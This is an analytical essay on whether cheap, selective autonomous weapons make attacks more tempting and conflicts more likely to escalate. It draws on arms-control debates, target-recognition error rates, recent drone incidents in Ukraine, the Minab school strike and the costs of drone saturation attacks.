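# Cheap, Selective Autonomous Weapons as an Escalation Risk

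## The claim and the terms it depends on

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Several companies already sell such weapons, mostly as small aircraft that search an area and dive onto whatever matches a target description. They are getting cheaper, and better at picking out particular kinds of people and objects. Some AI researchers and arms-control campaigners claim that this combination creates a danger that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons do not. Those weapons kill indiscriminately and bring condemnation, and probably retaliation, on whoever uses them, which gives leaders strong reasons to hold back. A cheap weapon that kills only the people its owner wants dead is less likely to provoke either. Governments and armed groups might therefore use it where they would never use a weapon of mass destruction, and a conflict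 that began with such an attack could escalate.

The best-known advocate of the claim is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the leading textbook on artificial intelligence. According to the UK Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), a transcript of evidence to a House of Lords committee, Russell warns that he expects autonomous weapons to be "very much more useful than nuclear weapons" because an attacker could choose victims by ethnicity, gender or age and would not leave a radioactive wasteland behind.

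### Autonomy, selectivity and mass destruction

Autonomy here has a quite limited meaning. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, spring 2022), Russell compares it to the autonomy of a chess program. People write and start the program, which then chooses moves in positions its programmers never saw. The Harpy, an Israeli missile that can circle over an area for up to six hours, works in much the same way. Its operators set the area and a target description, such as the radar signature of an anti-aircraft system, and the missile attacks whatever fits the description.

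A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition, however deadly it is, because a person picks each target. Russell also excludes missile-defence systems, which choose their own targets but aim at missiles rather than people. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone swarms and unconventional weapons, says in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021) that a landmine is a very simple autonomous weapon, though armed forces leave mines out of the discussion. For years, the British Ministry of Defence called machines autonomous only if they could grasp "higher-level intent", and called most others automated. Russell complained to the Lords committee that this definition would let Britain renounce autonomous weapons while giving up only weapons that may never exist.

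Selectivity is a weapon's ability to hit the people or objects its user wants hit and spare the rest, whether or not the attack is lawful. It is separate from autonomy. A sniper's rifle is highly selective but not autonomous, while a landmine acts on its own and kills whoever steps on it. A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another to carry out a shared task. A thousand drones that launch together but then each follow their own program are not a swarm. For this reason, Kallenborn doubted that the 75 drones India displayed at an army parade were a swarm.

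Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are conventionally defined as nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Whether drone swarms can also qualify is disputed. Kallenborn thinks they can, and cites a definition from the early years of the United Nations that allows for future weapons of comparable effect. Critics have told Kallenborn that only nuclear weapons really qualify. Kallenborn grants that no swarm would match the largest hydrogen bombs, but thinks a million drones could do harm on the scale of Hiroshima. Russell considers it self-evident that a weapon is a WMD if one person can kill a million people with it by typing a command.

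Calling a selective swarm a weapon of mass destruction (WMD) matters for law and diplomacy, but the label can obscure the claim. Kallenborn says that traditional WMDs can do enormous harm and that their users cannot control whom they harm. A selective swarm could also do enormous harm, but its users could control whom it harmed. That control makes the swarm an unusual WMD and, if the claim is right, would also make people more willing to use it.

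### How the argument developed

The argument grew out of a debate about accidental harm to civilians. In February 2013 the campaign group Human Rights Watch asked Russell to support a ban on "killer robots", and raised the possibility of a robot attacking children because they were playing with toy guns. A UN report that year warned that autonomous weapons might hit civilians by accident. The warning helped bring about the first talks on the subject, in 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects.

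Russell spoke at the next round in Geneva in April 2015, which 90 states attended, according to the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The task was to explain autonomy, judge whether the weapons were feasible, and set out the arguments for and against them. Mark Gubrud, who was there to speak for a group that wanted a ban, reported in The New Atlantis (2015) that Russell criticised the whole discussion for asking only whether the weapons of the next few years would be acceptable. Russell wanted the delegates to ask where an arms race would end.

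Russell argued that a weapon with no human aboard could be far smaller, cheaper and more agile than a tank or a soldier with a gun, and that a shipping container might one day hold a million of them. Since none would need a supervisor, they could all set out at the same time. The eventual result, in the words of the 2022 essay, would be "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction".

Russell chose this argument to suit his audience. Governments that distrust one another's morality were unlikely to be swayed by moral appeals, but they might listen to an appeal to self-interest, as the United States once had over biological weapons. In 1966 American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that such weapons, once perfected, would be cheap and widespread. In 1969 President Nixon renounced them because he had become convinced they would reduce American security. The appeal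 did not work in Geneva. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela were delighted, but the Americans and British were not. Russell thought this was because the two countries wanted to keep a military lead.

The biological precedent also has a weakness. Kallenborn argues that armed forces gave up chemical and biological weapons partly because the agents could blow back on the side that released them or drift onto civilians. Selective weapons don't have that problem, so strong states may be much less willing to give them up, even if they have the same reason to fear their spread as they had with germ weapons.

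In July 2015, AI researchers publicly made a version of the case in the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The signatories predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they need no rare or costly raw materials, and called them ideal for assassinations and for killing a particular ethnic group. Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, argued that a million Kalashnikovs kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, which takes something like a whole state, while a few people could acquire and program a million autonomous weapons. Russell calls this scalability. It follows from the definition of autonomy, because if no human has to attend to each attack, the number of attacks no longer depends on the number of humans.

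The film *Slaughterbots* came next, in November 2017. Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that the idea came from failing to get the risk across. A very senior Pentagon official had given an assurance that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the rogue AI of the *Terminator* films, but the researchers were not worried about that. Russell wrote a one-page outline, a production company turned it into a script, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the film.

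The short film *Slaughterbots* opens with the head of a fictional arms company showing an audience a tiny drone with face recognition and an explosive charge. The Drive's *Slaughterbots Short Film Warns of the Dangers of Weaponized Drones* quotes the sales pitch: "Just characterize him, release the swarm, and rest easy." Attackers whom nobody can identify then use the drones to kill members of the US Congress and students in several countries. The film is not evidence for the claim, since it is fiction and every drone in it is computer-generated, but it states the claim clearly because it combines low cost, free choice of victims and anonymity in one story.

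The Future of Life Institute counted over 70 million views of the film in *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021). At the CCW meeting where the film premiered, the Russian ambassador objected that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Earlier that year, a Turkish company had unveiled the Kargu, an attack drone advertised as able to strike human targets autonomously, though Turkey has since denied that it was ever autonomous. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write US policy on autonomous weapons, dismissed the film in CNAS (2017) as "very much science fiction". In CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), however, Scharre wrote that the two sides agree about what the technology can do but disagree about how institutions will react to it.

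The claim has changed little since. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark, who chairs the institute, warned of "weapons of assassination and mass destruction" in the hands of non-state actors. Assassination and mass destruction are very different uses of a weapon, so evidence about one may have little bearing on the other.

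### Three meanings of "discrimination"

Russell now regards the early focus on accidental targeting as "a strategic mistake" and blames both sides for it. Opponents said the weapons would hit civilians by accident. American and British delegates replied that automated targeting would be more precise and put fewer civilians at risk. Both arguments were about accuracy, and they left out what would happen if people used accurate weapons more often, for other purposes and against other targets. Part of the trouble is that people in the debate use "discrimination" to mean three separate things.

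Engineers use "selective" to mean that the software can recognize what it sees, such as telling a tank from a school bus or a soldier from a farmer. Developers can measure this ability. Russell told the Lords committee that it resembles what developers already test AI systems for, although an opponent can alter an object's appearance to fool the software.

Lawyers use "distinction" for the rule in the law of war that attackers must tell combatants from civilians and attack only combatants. A weapon that can recognize combatants helps its user obey this rule, but an attack may still be unlawful. The law also requires military necessity and proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain. In *Remarks on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Russell (2019) told a Dutch parliamentary committee that machines could probably tell combatants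 from civilians in most situations. He said they probably could not judge proportionality and necessity, so a human would have to do so beforehand for every attack the weapon might make.

The claim about escalation depends instead on the attacker's freedom to choose victims. This is discrimination in the sense in which an employer discriminates. In *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'*, Fichou's (2025) interview for the news agency AFP, Russell gave the example of an order to "kill anyone who fits the following description", where the description might be an age, a gender, an ethnic group, a religion or one particular person. Some of these are more plausible than others, because a machine can match a face to a photograph, but a person's religion is often not visible.

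Better recognition can serve both a lawful commander and a murderer. In a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Scharre presents the hopeful case that machines "could better discriminate between civilians and enemy combatants" and so reduce harm. Russell objects that this assumes autonomous weapons will fight the same battles, against the same people, as human soldiers would, which is like assuming that armies would fire cruise missiles only where they once threw spears. Russell also finds it inconsistent to argue that robots would do better because trained soldiers break the rules so often, and then to trust dictators and terrorists to keep their robots within the rules.

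This reply is good, but Russell goes too far in treating accuracy as a distraction. A weapon that often hits the wrong people is not selective, and whoever uses it will have to answer for the mistakes. The debate over accidental targeting therefore supplies much of the evidence on whether a selective attack really has few political consequences for the attacker.

### The attack inequality

A short formula helps to keep the parts of the claim apart. An attack pays, from the attacker's point of view, if

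V > K + H + qR

Here V is what the attack is worth to the attacker and K is its material cost. H is the political and moral cost of harming people the attacker did not mean to hit. The last term multiplies q, the chance that someone identifies and punishes the attacker, by R, the cost of that punishment. The inequality is a bookkeeping device. Nobody has tested it as a model, and its terms have no common unit. Its parts are nonetheless recognisable in what advocates say: when Russell called the weapons "cheap, effective, unattributable", the three adjectives were claims about K, V and q. Filled in loosely, it looks like this:

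| Term | Nuclear strike on a city | Small selective drone attack |
|---|---|---|
| V, worth to the attacker | Possibly huge if it forces a surrender, less if the attacker wanted the city | The deaths of particular people, which may matter a great deal or very little |
| K, material cost | Very high for anyone who has to build the weapon first | Low |
| H, cost of unintended harm | Enormous | Low, if the weapon works as its user intends |
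| q, chance of punishment | Close to 1 | Uncertain |
| R, cost of punishment | Perhaps the attacker's own cities | Uncertain, probably far smaller |

Against an opponent that can strike back, R alone makes the nuclear strike a very bad choice. The result for the drone attack depends on q and R, which the table describes most vaguely. Rearranging the inequality shows that the attacker gains only if q is smaller than (V − K − H) / R. Suppose, in invented units, that V is 10, K is 1 and R is 40. With a crude weapon that kills bystanders, H might be 6, and the attacker gains only if the chance of punishment is below 7.5%. With a selective weapon, H might be 1, and the limit rises to 20%. If the victim's government also thinks a few deaths are not worth a war, so that R falls to 12, the limit rises to about 67%. The numbers prove nothing, but they illustrate how selectivity could matter in two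 ways, by lowering H and by making the victim less willing to retaliate.

Deterrence by punishment means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation, and it works through q and R. It depends on attribution, which means identifying the attacker with enough confidence to act. Deterrence by denial means preventing an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. Good defences lower the V an attacker can expect, and they raise K because the attacker needs more weapons to get the same result.

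Some costs are hard to place in the formula. H covers only the people the attacker did not mean to hit, so someone who sets out to murder a minority and hits nobody else has an H close to zero, and the outrage at such a crime has to be counted in R. Outsiders can condemn an attacker only if they know who it is, so part of H depends on q. All the values are the attacker's own estimates, which may be badly wrong.

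K also needs care. Russell told the UK Parliament committee that small autonomous weapons might cost as little as a landmine, about £6, and might spread as assault rifles have, with around 100 million AK-47s outside government hands. That is a guess about mass production. Russell thinks that without factories, a group such as Islamic State could only convert civilian drones on a small scale, where autonomy would bring no particular advantage because human pilots are for now more effective. Russell similarly told Crowder in 2017 that one may as well use pilots for a few dozen drones, and that only tens of thousands require autonomy. Kallenborn notes that jamming is an exception, because a defender can't stop a drone by cutting a radio link it doesn't need.

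The claim faces a difficulty because autonomy saves the attacker most in a very large attack, while the political consequences are most likely to stay limited in a small one. An attacker who wants to kill one person can also use a rifle or a bomb, so for the claim to hold, a drone attack has to be worthwhile where those older methods would not be.

The following sections examine these terms. How well the weapons recognise their targets determines whether H can be low. The limits on mass attack affect K and how much V an attacker can expect once defenders respond. The comparison of selective with indiscriminate weapons tests whether people hold back less when H is low, and the section on attribution covers q and R. Targeted killing, the deliberate killing of a chosen individual by a state or organised group, is the best place to look for a high V at a small scale, especially in decapitation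 strikes, which aim to kill or isolate an opponent's top leaders.

The inequality has no term for what happens after the attack. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intended it. Attackers who misjudge how the other side will respond may start a war with an attack that seemed worthwhile. In a state of crisis instability, each side gains by striking first, so fear of attack can itself cause war. The section on how a selective strike can lead to a wider war covers both misjudgment and crisis instability. The section on rules covers which agreements would raise K, H, q or R enough to make attacks less attractive.

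## How well autonomous weapons tell targets apart

An attack on selected people can do the attacker little political damage only if it hits those people and few others. H, the damage to the attacker from unintended harm, therefore depends on how well the weapon recognises what is in front of it. Recognition takes several steps, each prone to different mistakes.

### From detecting an object to recognising a person

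The software first has to detect that part of a camera image is an object and not background. It may miss a soldier under a camouflage net, or report a shadow as a vehicle. It then classifies the object as, for example, a truck, soldier or fuel tank. The usual mistake at this stage is to confuse things that look alike from the air, such as a bus and a troop carrier. Software with a fixed list of categories may also assign an unfamiliar object to the closest one.

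Identification is harder, because the software has to tell a particular group or individual from others in the same category. A uniform may be enough to identify an army. To find one person, the software has to compare faces with stored photographs, and it may match a stranger or miss the right person if they have turned away or put on a hat. For a religion or an ethnic group, there may be nothing reliable to compare, and the software would be guessing from clothes or neighbourhood.

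If a system gets 90% of cases right at each of these three steps, and the errors are independent, it gets all three right in only about 73% of cases.

Armed forces publish very little about how well target recognition works outside the laboratory. Livingstone (2026), in the Military Times article *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites Pentagon figures for the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps American forces find targets. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30%.

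These figures were first published in 2024, and newer software may do much better. They also describe a system that advises people, not a weapon that attacks by itself, and they combine missed targets and false alarms, which have very different consequences for people on the ground. Still, they show how much accuracy can depend on the weather, and an opponent who hides lowers it further. The Ukrainian drone makers who spoke to Livingstone all said they leave the final decision to strike to a human operator. They have a legal reason to say so, since Ukraine forbids its drones to choose human targets on their own in the last stage of an attack, but they also know better than most companies how their software performs at the front.

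Better numbers may not exist even in secret. The American military says it cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning, according to Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in air strikes. The question was about a night in February 2024 when American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Without knowing which strikes used the software, the military cannot work out how often the software was wrong.

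### Why a good recogniser can still pick mostly the wrong people

Suppose a system recognises 95% of targets and wrongly flags only 2% of everyone else. If 1,000 people are in view and 10 of them are targets, it will flag an average of 9.5 targets and 19.8 other people. About two-thirds of the roughly 29 people it flags will not be targets.

Each bystander has only a small chance of setting off a false alarm, but there are 99 bystanders for every target. The table shows that the same system does very well in a trench and very badly in a crowd, assuming throughout that it recognises 95% of targets.

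| People in view | Targets among them | Others wrongly flagged | Targets flagged | Others flagged | Share of those flagged who are targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 2% | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.2% | 9.5 | 2 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 2% | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2% | 0.95 | 200 | 0.5% |

Finding every target instead of 95% of them would raise the share in the first row only from 32% to 34%. Cutting false alarms helps more. Developers can do this by having the system flag only high-confidence matches, but it then misses more targets. A second look helps less than one might hope, because whatever caused the first mistake, such as a similar face or a farmer carrying a long tool, will probably cause it again.

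The last row poses the biggest problem for the scenario in *Slaughterbots*, in which drones pick out named people. Searching for one face among 10,000 requires a false-alarm rate far below 2%. An attacker who knows which building the victim is in has far fewer people to search, but is then relying mostly on intelligence to select the target, and a sniper could use the same intelligence.

In the first row, only 32% of the people the system flags are targets, which would be an appalling result for a commander who has to obey the law. But the system spares 98% of bystanders, which no nuclear weapon could do. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that the weapon kills only the people it flags.

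### Three cases from the field

Public evidence about autonomous weapons that may have attacked people comes down to a handful of incidents, and none yields an error rate.

The oldest case is from Libya in 2020. A UN panel of experts wrote that the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones used there could attack with no data link to an operator, and described this as "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) notes that the panel's report does not make clear whether the drones killed anyone. The panel described the drones' programming, which is not evidence that a drone picked out a person, let alone the right person, and Turkey's denial puts even the programming in dispute.

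The second incident happened in Ukraine around mid-2024 but became public only in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in "Terminator mode". The drones had no video link, and searched for targets and attacked them with no human involved. Human pilots later flew other drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

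This test is the best evidence so far that an autonomous weapon has killed people on purpose, but the evidence comes from one man who makes and supplies drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and probably won't, since officially it has no such weapons. The test is even weaker evidence of selectivity. Kokhanovskyy boasted that "everything it sees will be killed", so the operators chose a place where they expected to find only enemies, and the drones did not have to tell soldiers from anyone else. The ten drones reportedly hit about two men and a truck, and nobody has said what else they hit, if anything. One academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown that keeping humans involved works better.

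The third incident is better documented, and The New York Times published an investigation of it in August. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the operators sent the drone towards a particular petrol station and left it to choose its final target there. Its developers had trained it to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a building and blew up close by. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone that used an autonomous system.

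The case for full autonomy is strong but one-sided. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the American investigation, sets out what Ukrainian officials and experts found:

- The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for talking to an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them sent any radio signals.
- The drones contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars.
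- The data on the computer was not encrypted, and included images of the terrain along with code listing the kinds of objects to attack.

All of this evidence comes from one side in the war. The reporters photographed computers from two other drones, but the investigation does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Even so, it would take an odd combination of mistakes to explain a drone with a camera, a target list and no radio as anything other than an autonomous weapon.

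The software may not have misidentified anything in Zaporizhzhia. It was searching for propane tanks, and there were propane tanks at the petrol station, but the drone could not fly round a building to reach them. Steering is a separate source of harm to bystanders, and better recognition will not remove it. Even a perfect flight might not have spared anyone, since people stop at petrol stations and propane explodes. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

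Russia and Ukraine are still experimenting with drones that choose their own targets. According to Meduza, they have so far used machine vision on a large scale only to keep a drone locked on to a target that a human had already chosen. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous targeting in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukraine has tested its own version in Crimea. A jammed drone sends nothing back, so the people who launched it may never learn what it detected before it attacked. The first reliable error rates will probably come from examining wreckage and craters.

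### An accurate weapon and the wrong target

Target recognition can also fail before launch. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, while Iranian authorities gave a toll of at least 175. Cruise missiles are not autonomous weapons in the sense used here, because people choose their targets. But nothing suggests that these missiles missed, which points to an error in identifying the target.

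The UN mission rejected the possibility that the missiles were meant for the Iranian military facility next door, according to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*. It concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building and found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. That does not mean the planners knew the building was a school. According to *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters report published by Ynetnews, the investigators said American forces acted recklessly, which fits planners who aimed at a building without finding out what it was now used for.

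The school had once been part of a naval base. According to Hürriyet Daily News, a preliminary American inquiry found that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article relaying American press reports, adds that commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

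How much AI contributed is much less clear. American officials have said openly that Maven was important to the campaign as a whole. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that they relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Nobody has shown what role, if any, Claude played in the strike on the school.

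The fullest account of the Minab strike is Bloomberg's, which relies on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review and is summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Military records still labelled the school as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps site, and Maven then included it among its recommended targets. Some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much, and specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or launched the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believes a person made the final decision, though this is an informed opinion, not testimony. The Pentagon has not published its findings.

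Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* mostly fits with Bloomberg's account, though its verdict sounds like the opposite. People let a record go out of date, software passed it along with a recommendation, and other people accepted the recommendation. The two accounts disagree over what would have happened without Maven. The old record would have misled human planners too, but the software cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some staff expected it to flag outdated information by itself. Palantir, which makes the software, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. So the staff may have thought the software was checking the records, while Palantir thought that was the staff's job.

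Even a very accurate target list is dangerous at this speed. If 1% of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong and all are struck, ten strikes hit the wrong place, and accurate missiles make each strike more likely to destroy whatever is there. An autonomous weapon with the same coordinates and no way to check them would also have hit the wrong place at Minab.

### Can swarms discriminate?

Kallenborn gives the most sweeping reason to doubt that autonomous weapons can be selective, arguing in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that armed, fully autonomous swarms are "inherently" unable to distinguish military from civilian targets. This is one of Kallenborn's reasons for classing them as weapons of mass destruction. Kallenborn reasons that someone or something has to coordinate every drone in a swarm so that they do the job without colliding. People can't keep up as the number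 of drones grows, so large swarms will tend to choose targets by themselves.

The other half of the argument is that autonomous weapons choose targets badly. An armed enemy soldier in uniform is usually a lawful target, but not if sick or wounded, although a wounded soldier who is pointing a gun may still be one. The software has to tell armed people from unarmed ones, enemies from friends, and rifles from rakes, even when they are partly hidden or disguised. Kallenborn thought that doing this reliably might take near-human artificial intelligence, and doubted that such AI would arrive soon, if ever.

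That forecast looks much weaker now, because AI systems have become far more capable since the essay appeared. But the most capable ones run in data centres, and a small drone that has lost its radio link has only its onboard computer. "Inherently" is also too strong given Kallenborn's own examples. Kallenborn concedes that the task is easier at sea, where there are no trees in the way and warships look unlike fishing boats, though it is still hard. The argument shows only that recognition is difficult in crowded places on land.

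The American and British case that automated targeting would be more precise rests on a comparison with soldiers, who get frightened and tired and make terrible mistakes. El País's *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) reports that some experts consider autonomous weapons safer, while the International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes using them with no human involved.

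The Minab case gives some support to the argument for automation. Semafor explains that human reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. Anyone who compared old and new satellite images, however, would have seen new walls and a separate entrance. Computers are good at comparing images and don't lose concentration after thousands of them. An automated check connected to the analyst's note might have saved the school. But human analysts did better than the software in the Pentagon's own figures for Maven, which weakens the argument. Supporters are claiming that the software will eventually overtake the analysts, and for some tasks, in good weather, perhaps it already has.

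The two sides mostly have different weapons in mind. American policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which suggests a commander who sends a few weapons into a limited area after checking who is there. Kallenborn is worried about thousands of drones that nobody could supervise. If one soldier mistakes a tool for a rifle, the rest of the company may not, but a thousand drones running the same software will probably all make the same mistake. An average error rate doesn't show this, because the same low rate could come from many small errors in many places or from one disaster in a town where farmers carry a tool that the drones mistake for a rifle.

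The claim about escalation is in tension with Kallenborn's argument. If swarms cannot tell people apart, they lose their supposed advantage over chemical weapons and draw much of the same condemnation.

### How much accuracy an attacker needs

Human Rights Watch (2026) notes in its assessment of Minab that the law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to cancel the attack if it turns out not to be. A weapon that fails this test can still be selective enough for an attacker who ignores the law. Such an attacker may need only to hit enough of the right people and keep the weapon away from their own side. Choosing where and when to attack can achieve much of this, as it did near Bakhmut. Kallenborn cites the firebombing of Dresden, the Syrian government's chemical attacks and several genocides as evidence that some states will disregard civilians,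 and says that terror was a goal in itself for the Iraqi regime. For an attacker who wants terror, the deaths of bystanders add to V, the value of the attack.

Errors affect some attackers more than others, as the invented numbers from the previous section illustrate. With V at 10, the material cost K at 1, H at 1 and the punishment R at 40, an attack was worthwhile as long as the chance of punishment stayed below 20%. Suppose the weapon performs as in the first row of the table, so that two of every three victims are bystanders. For a government that cares about its reputation, H might rise back to 6, as with a crude weapon, which alone would lower the limit to 7.5%. For an attacker who doesn't care about bystanders, H is zero and the errors only waste drones. Killing one target takes about three attacks, so K rises to 3 and the limit is 17.5%. Perfect recognition would raise the limit only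 to 22.5%.

Attackers who don't care about killing bystanders can manage with poor target recognition and gain little from improving it. The attackers whom an accurate weapon would make freer to act are those who had held back for fear of killing bystanders, and they need the accuracy most. The new danger from indifferent attackers comes mainly from the weapons' low cost, and perhaps from anonymity.

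The claim that these weapons are selective is strongest when they are compared with weapons of mass destruction. A drone attack that killed 10 targets and 20 bystanders out of 1,000 people would be a crime, but the city would survive. A government has more room for restraint after 30 deaths than after losing a city. Recognition also doesn't need to be good for attacks on fuel tanks, radars or ships, because they look distinctive.

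Weak recognition does more to undermine the idea that an attack could kill only the chosen group and that hardly anyone else would mind. Killing people by religion or ethnicity is the most frightening of Russell's examples and the one that recognition supports least. Murderers who don't mind mistakes could still try, as they have before with lists, identity cards and guesses about surnames. But they would also kill many outsiders, who have relatives, allies and governments. Those deaths can raise both R and H, which brings the victims' side closer to retaliation even if the attacker feels no remorse.

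Attackers also act on what they expect the weapon to do, and sales pitches and tests in good weather may mislead them. A government that expects a clean strike might order one it would have refused had it known the real error rate. The planners of the Minab strike presumably expected to destroy part of a naval base, and they had some of the most accurate missiles in the world.

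## What a mass attack could do and what limits it

How much harm Russell's scalable weapons could do depends on the cost of each weapon and the share that get through. Dividing the cost by the share gives the cost per arrival, so if a drone costs $1,000 and one in ten gets through, each arrival costs $10,000. K, the material cost in the attack inequality, is the cost per arrival multiplied by the number of arrivals the attacker needs. A defender who stops more drones therefore raises K, even if the drones stay cheap.

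### What the drones cost

The best-documented prices are for long-range one-way drones, which fly hundreds of kilometres to a fixed location and explode there. The most common is the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia now builds itself. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts its cost at about $35,000. UNITED24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian government, reports that other CSIS estimates from 2025 range from $20,000 to $50,000, and that Ukrainian analysts find $50,000 to $70,000 more realistic. Mass production has cut the price by at least three-quarters, from about $300,000. Ukraine's long-range FP-1 costs about $55,000, and its makers were building around 100 a day.

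Russia makes far more small drones than long-range ones. In April 2025 President Putin said that Russia had produced 1.5 million drones in the past year, according to a Reuters report cited in *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. Nearly all of them must have been small drones for use near the front, because Russia was then launching only about 1,000 Shaheds a week, according to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*.

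The computer that investigators found in Russia's autonomous drones at Zaporizhzhia alone costs a few hundred dollars, so $500 is a low estimate for a complete small drone that chooses its own targets. Russell's guess of £6 for a mass-produced weapon is about sixty times lower. Mass production could close part of that gap, but the Shahed's price fell only by a factor of four to nine. Better software and longer range would also push costs back up, as Kallenborn (2020) expected in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for the US Air Force.

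### How a defence saturates

A defence saturates when more drones come than it can stop. Suppose the guns, jammers and interceptors around a city can stop 60 drones in a night. If the attacker sends 100, 40 get through, and if it sends 200, 140 get through, so doubling the attack multiplies the number that get through by 3.5. At $35,000 a drone, the attacker's cost for each one that gets through falls from $87,500 to $50,000.

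All of this depends on the defence stopping a fixed number of drones. It might instead stop a fixed share, for example because each drone has the same chance of being intercepted. Doubling the attack would then only double the number that get through.

| Drones launched | Arrivals if the defence can stop 60 | Arrivals if it can stop 120 | Arrivals if it stops 60% of any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
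| 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 200 | 140 | 80 | 80 |
| 300 | 240 | 180 | 120 |

Extra capacity helps the defender as abruptly as extra drones help the attacker. A city that doubles its capacity from 60 drones to 120 can stop all of an attack of 100. If the attacker also doubles its attack, to 200 drones, 40% get through again, but that is now 80 drones instead of 40. A rich attacker can therefore do more damage every year even if the defence grows at the same rate.

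### What happened over Ukraine

Russia's air campaign against Ukraine is the largest test of this arithmetic so far. The average attack grew from about 100 drones and missiles in 2022 to nearly 300 in 2025, according to CSIS's *The New Salvo War*. In March 2026, Russia launched more one-way drones than in the 23 months from September 2022 to July 2024, according to Euromaidan Press's *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026).

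The totals in the next table all ultimately come from Ukrainian military reports, which the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, compiles every month. Ukraine's Ministry of Defense (2026) published the figures for March, and the newsletter Owl Insight (2026) added up those for November in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*. May's launches are the 7,717 weapons of all kinds that the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026) counted, minus 212 missiles. The last column is calculated at $35,000 for every drone.

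| Month | Launched | Not stopped | Share not stopped | Price of one arrival | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 987 | 19% | $182,000 | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| February 2026 | 5,059 | 658 | 13% | $269,000 | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| March 2026 | 6,463 | 630 | 10% | $359,000 | Ukraine's Ministry of Defense |
| May 2026 | about 7,500 | about 640 | 8.5% | $412,000 | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
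| November 2026 | 6,421 | 1,137 | 18% | $198,000 | Owl Insight |

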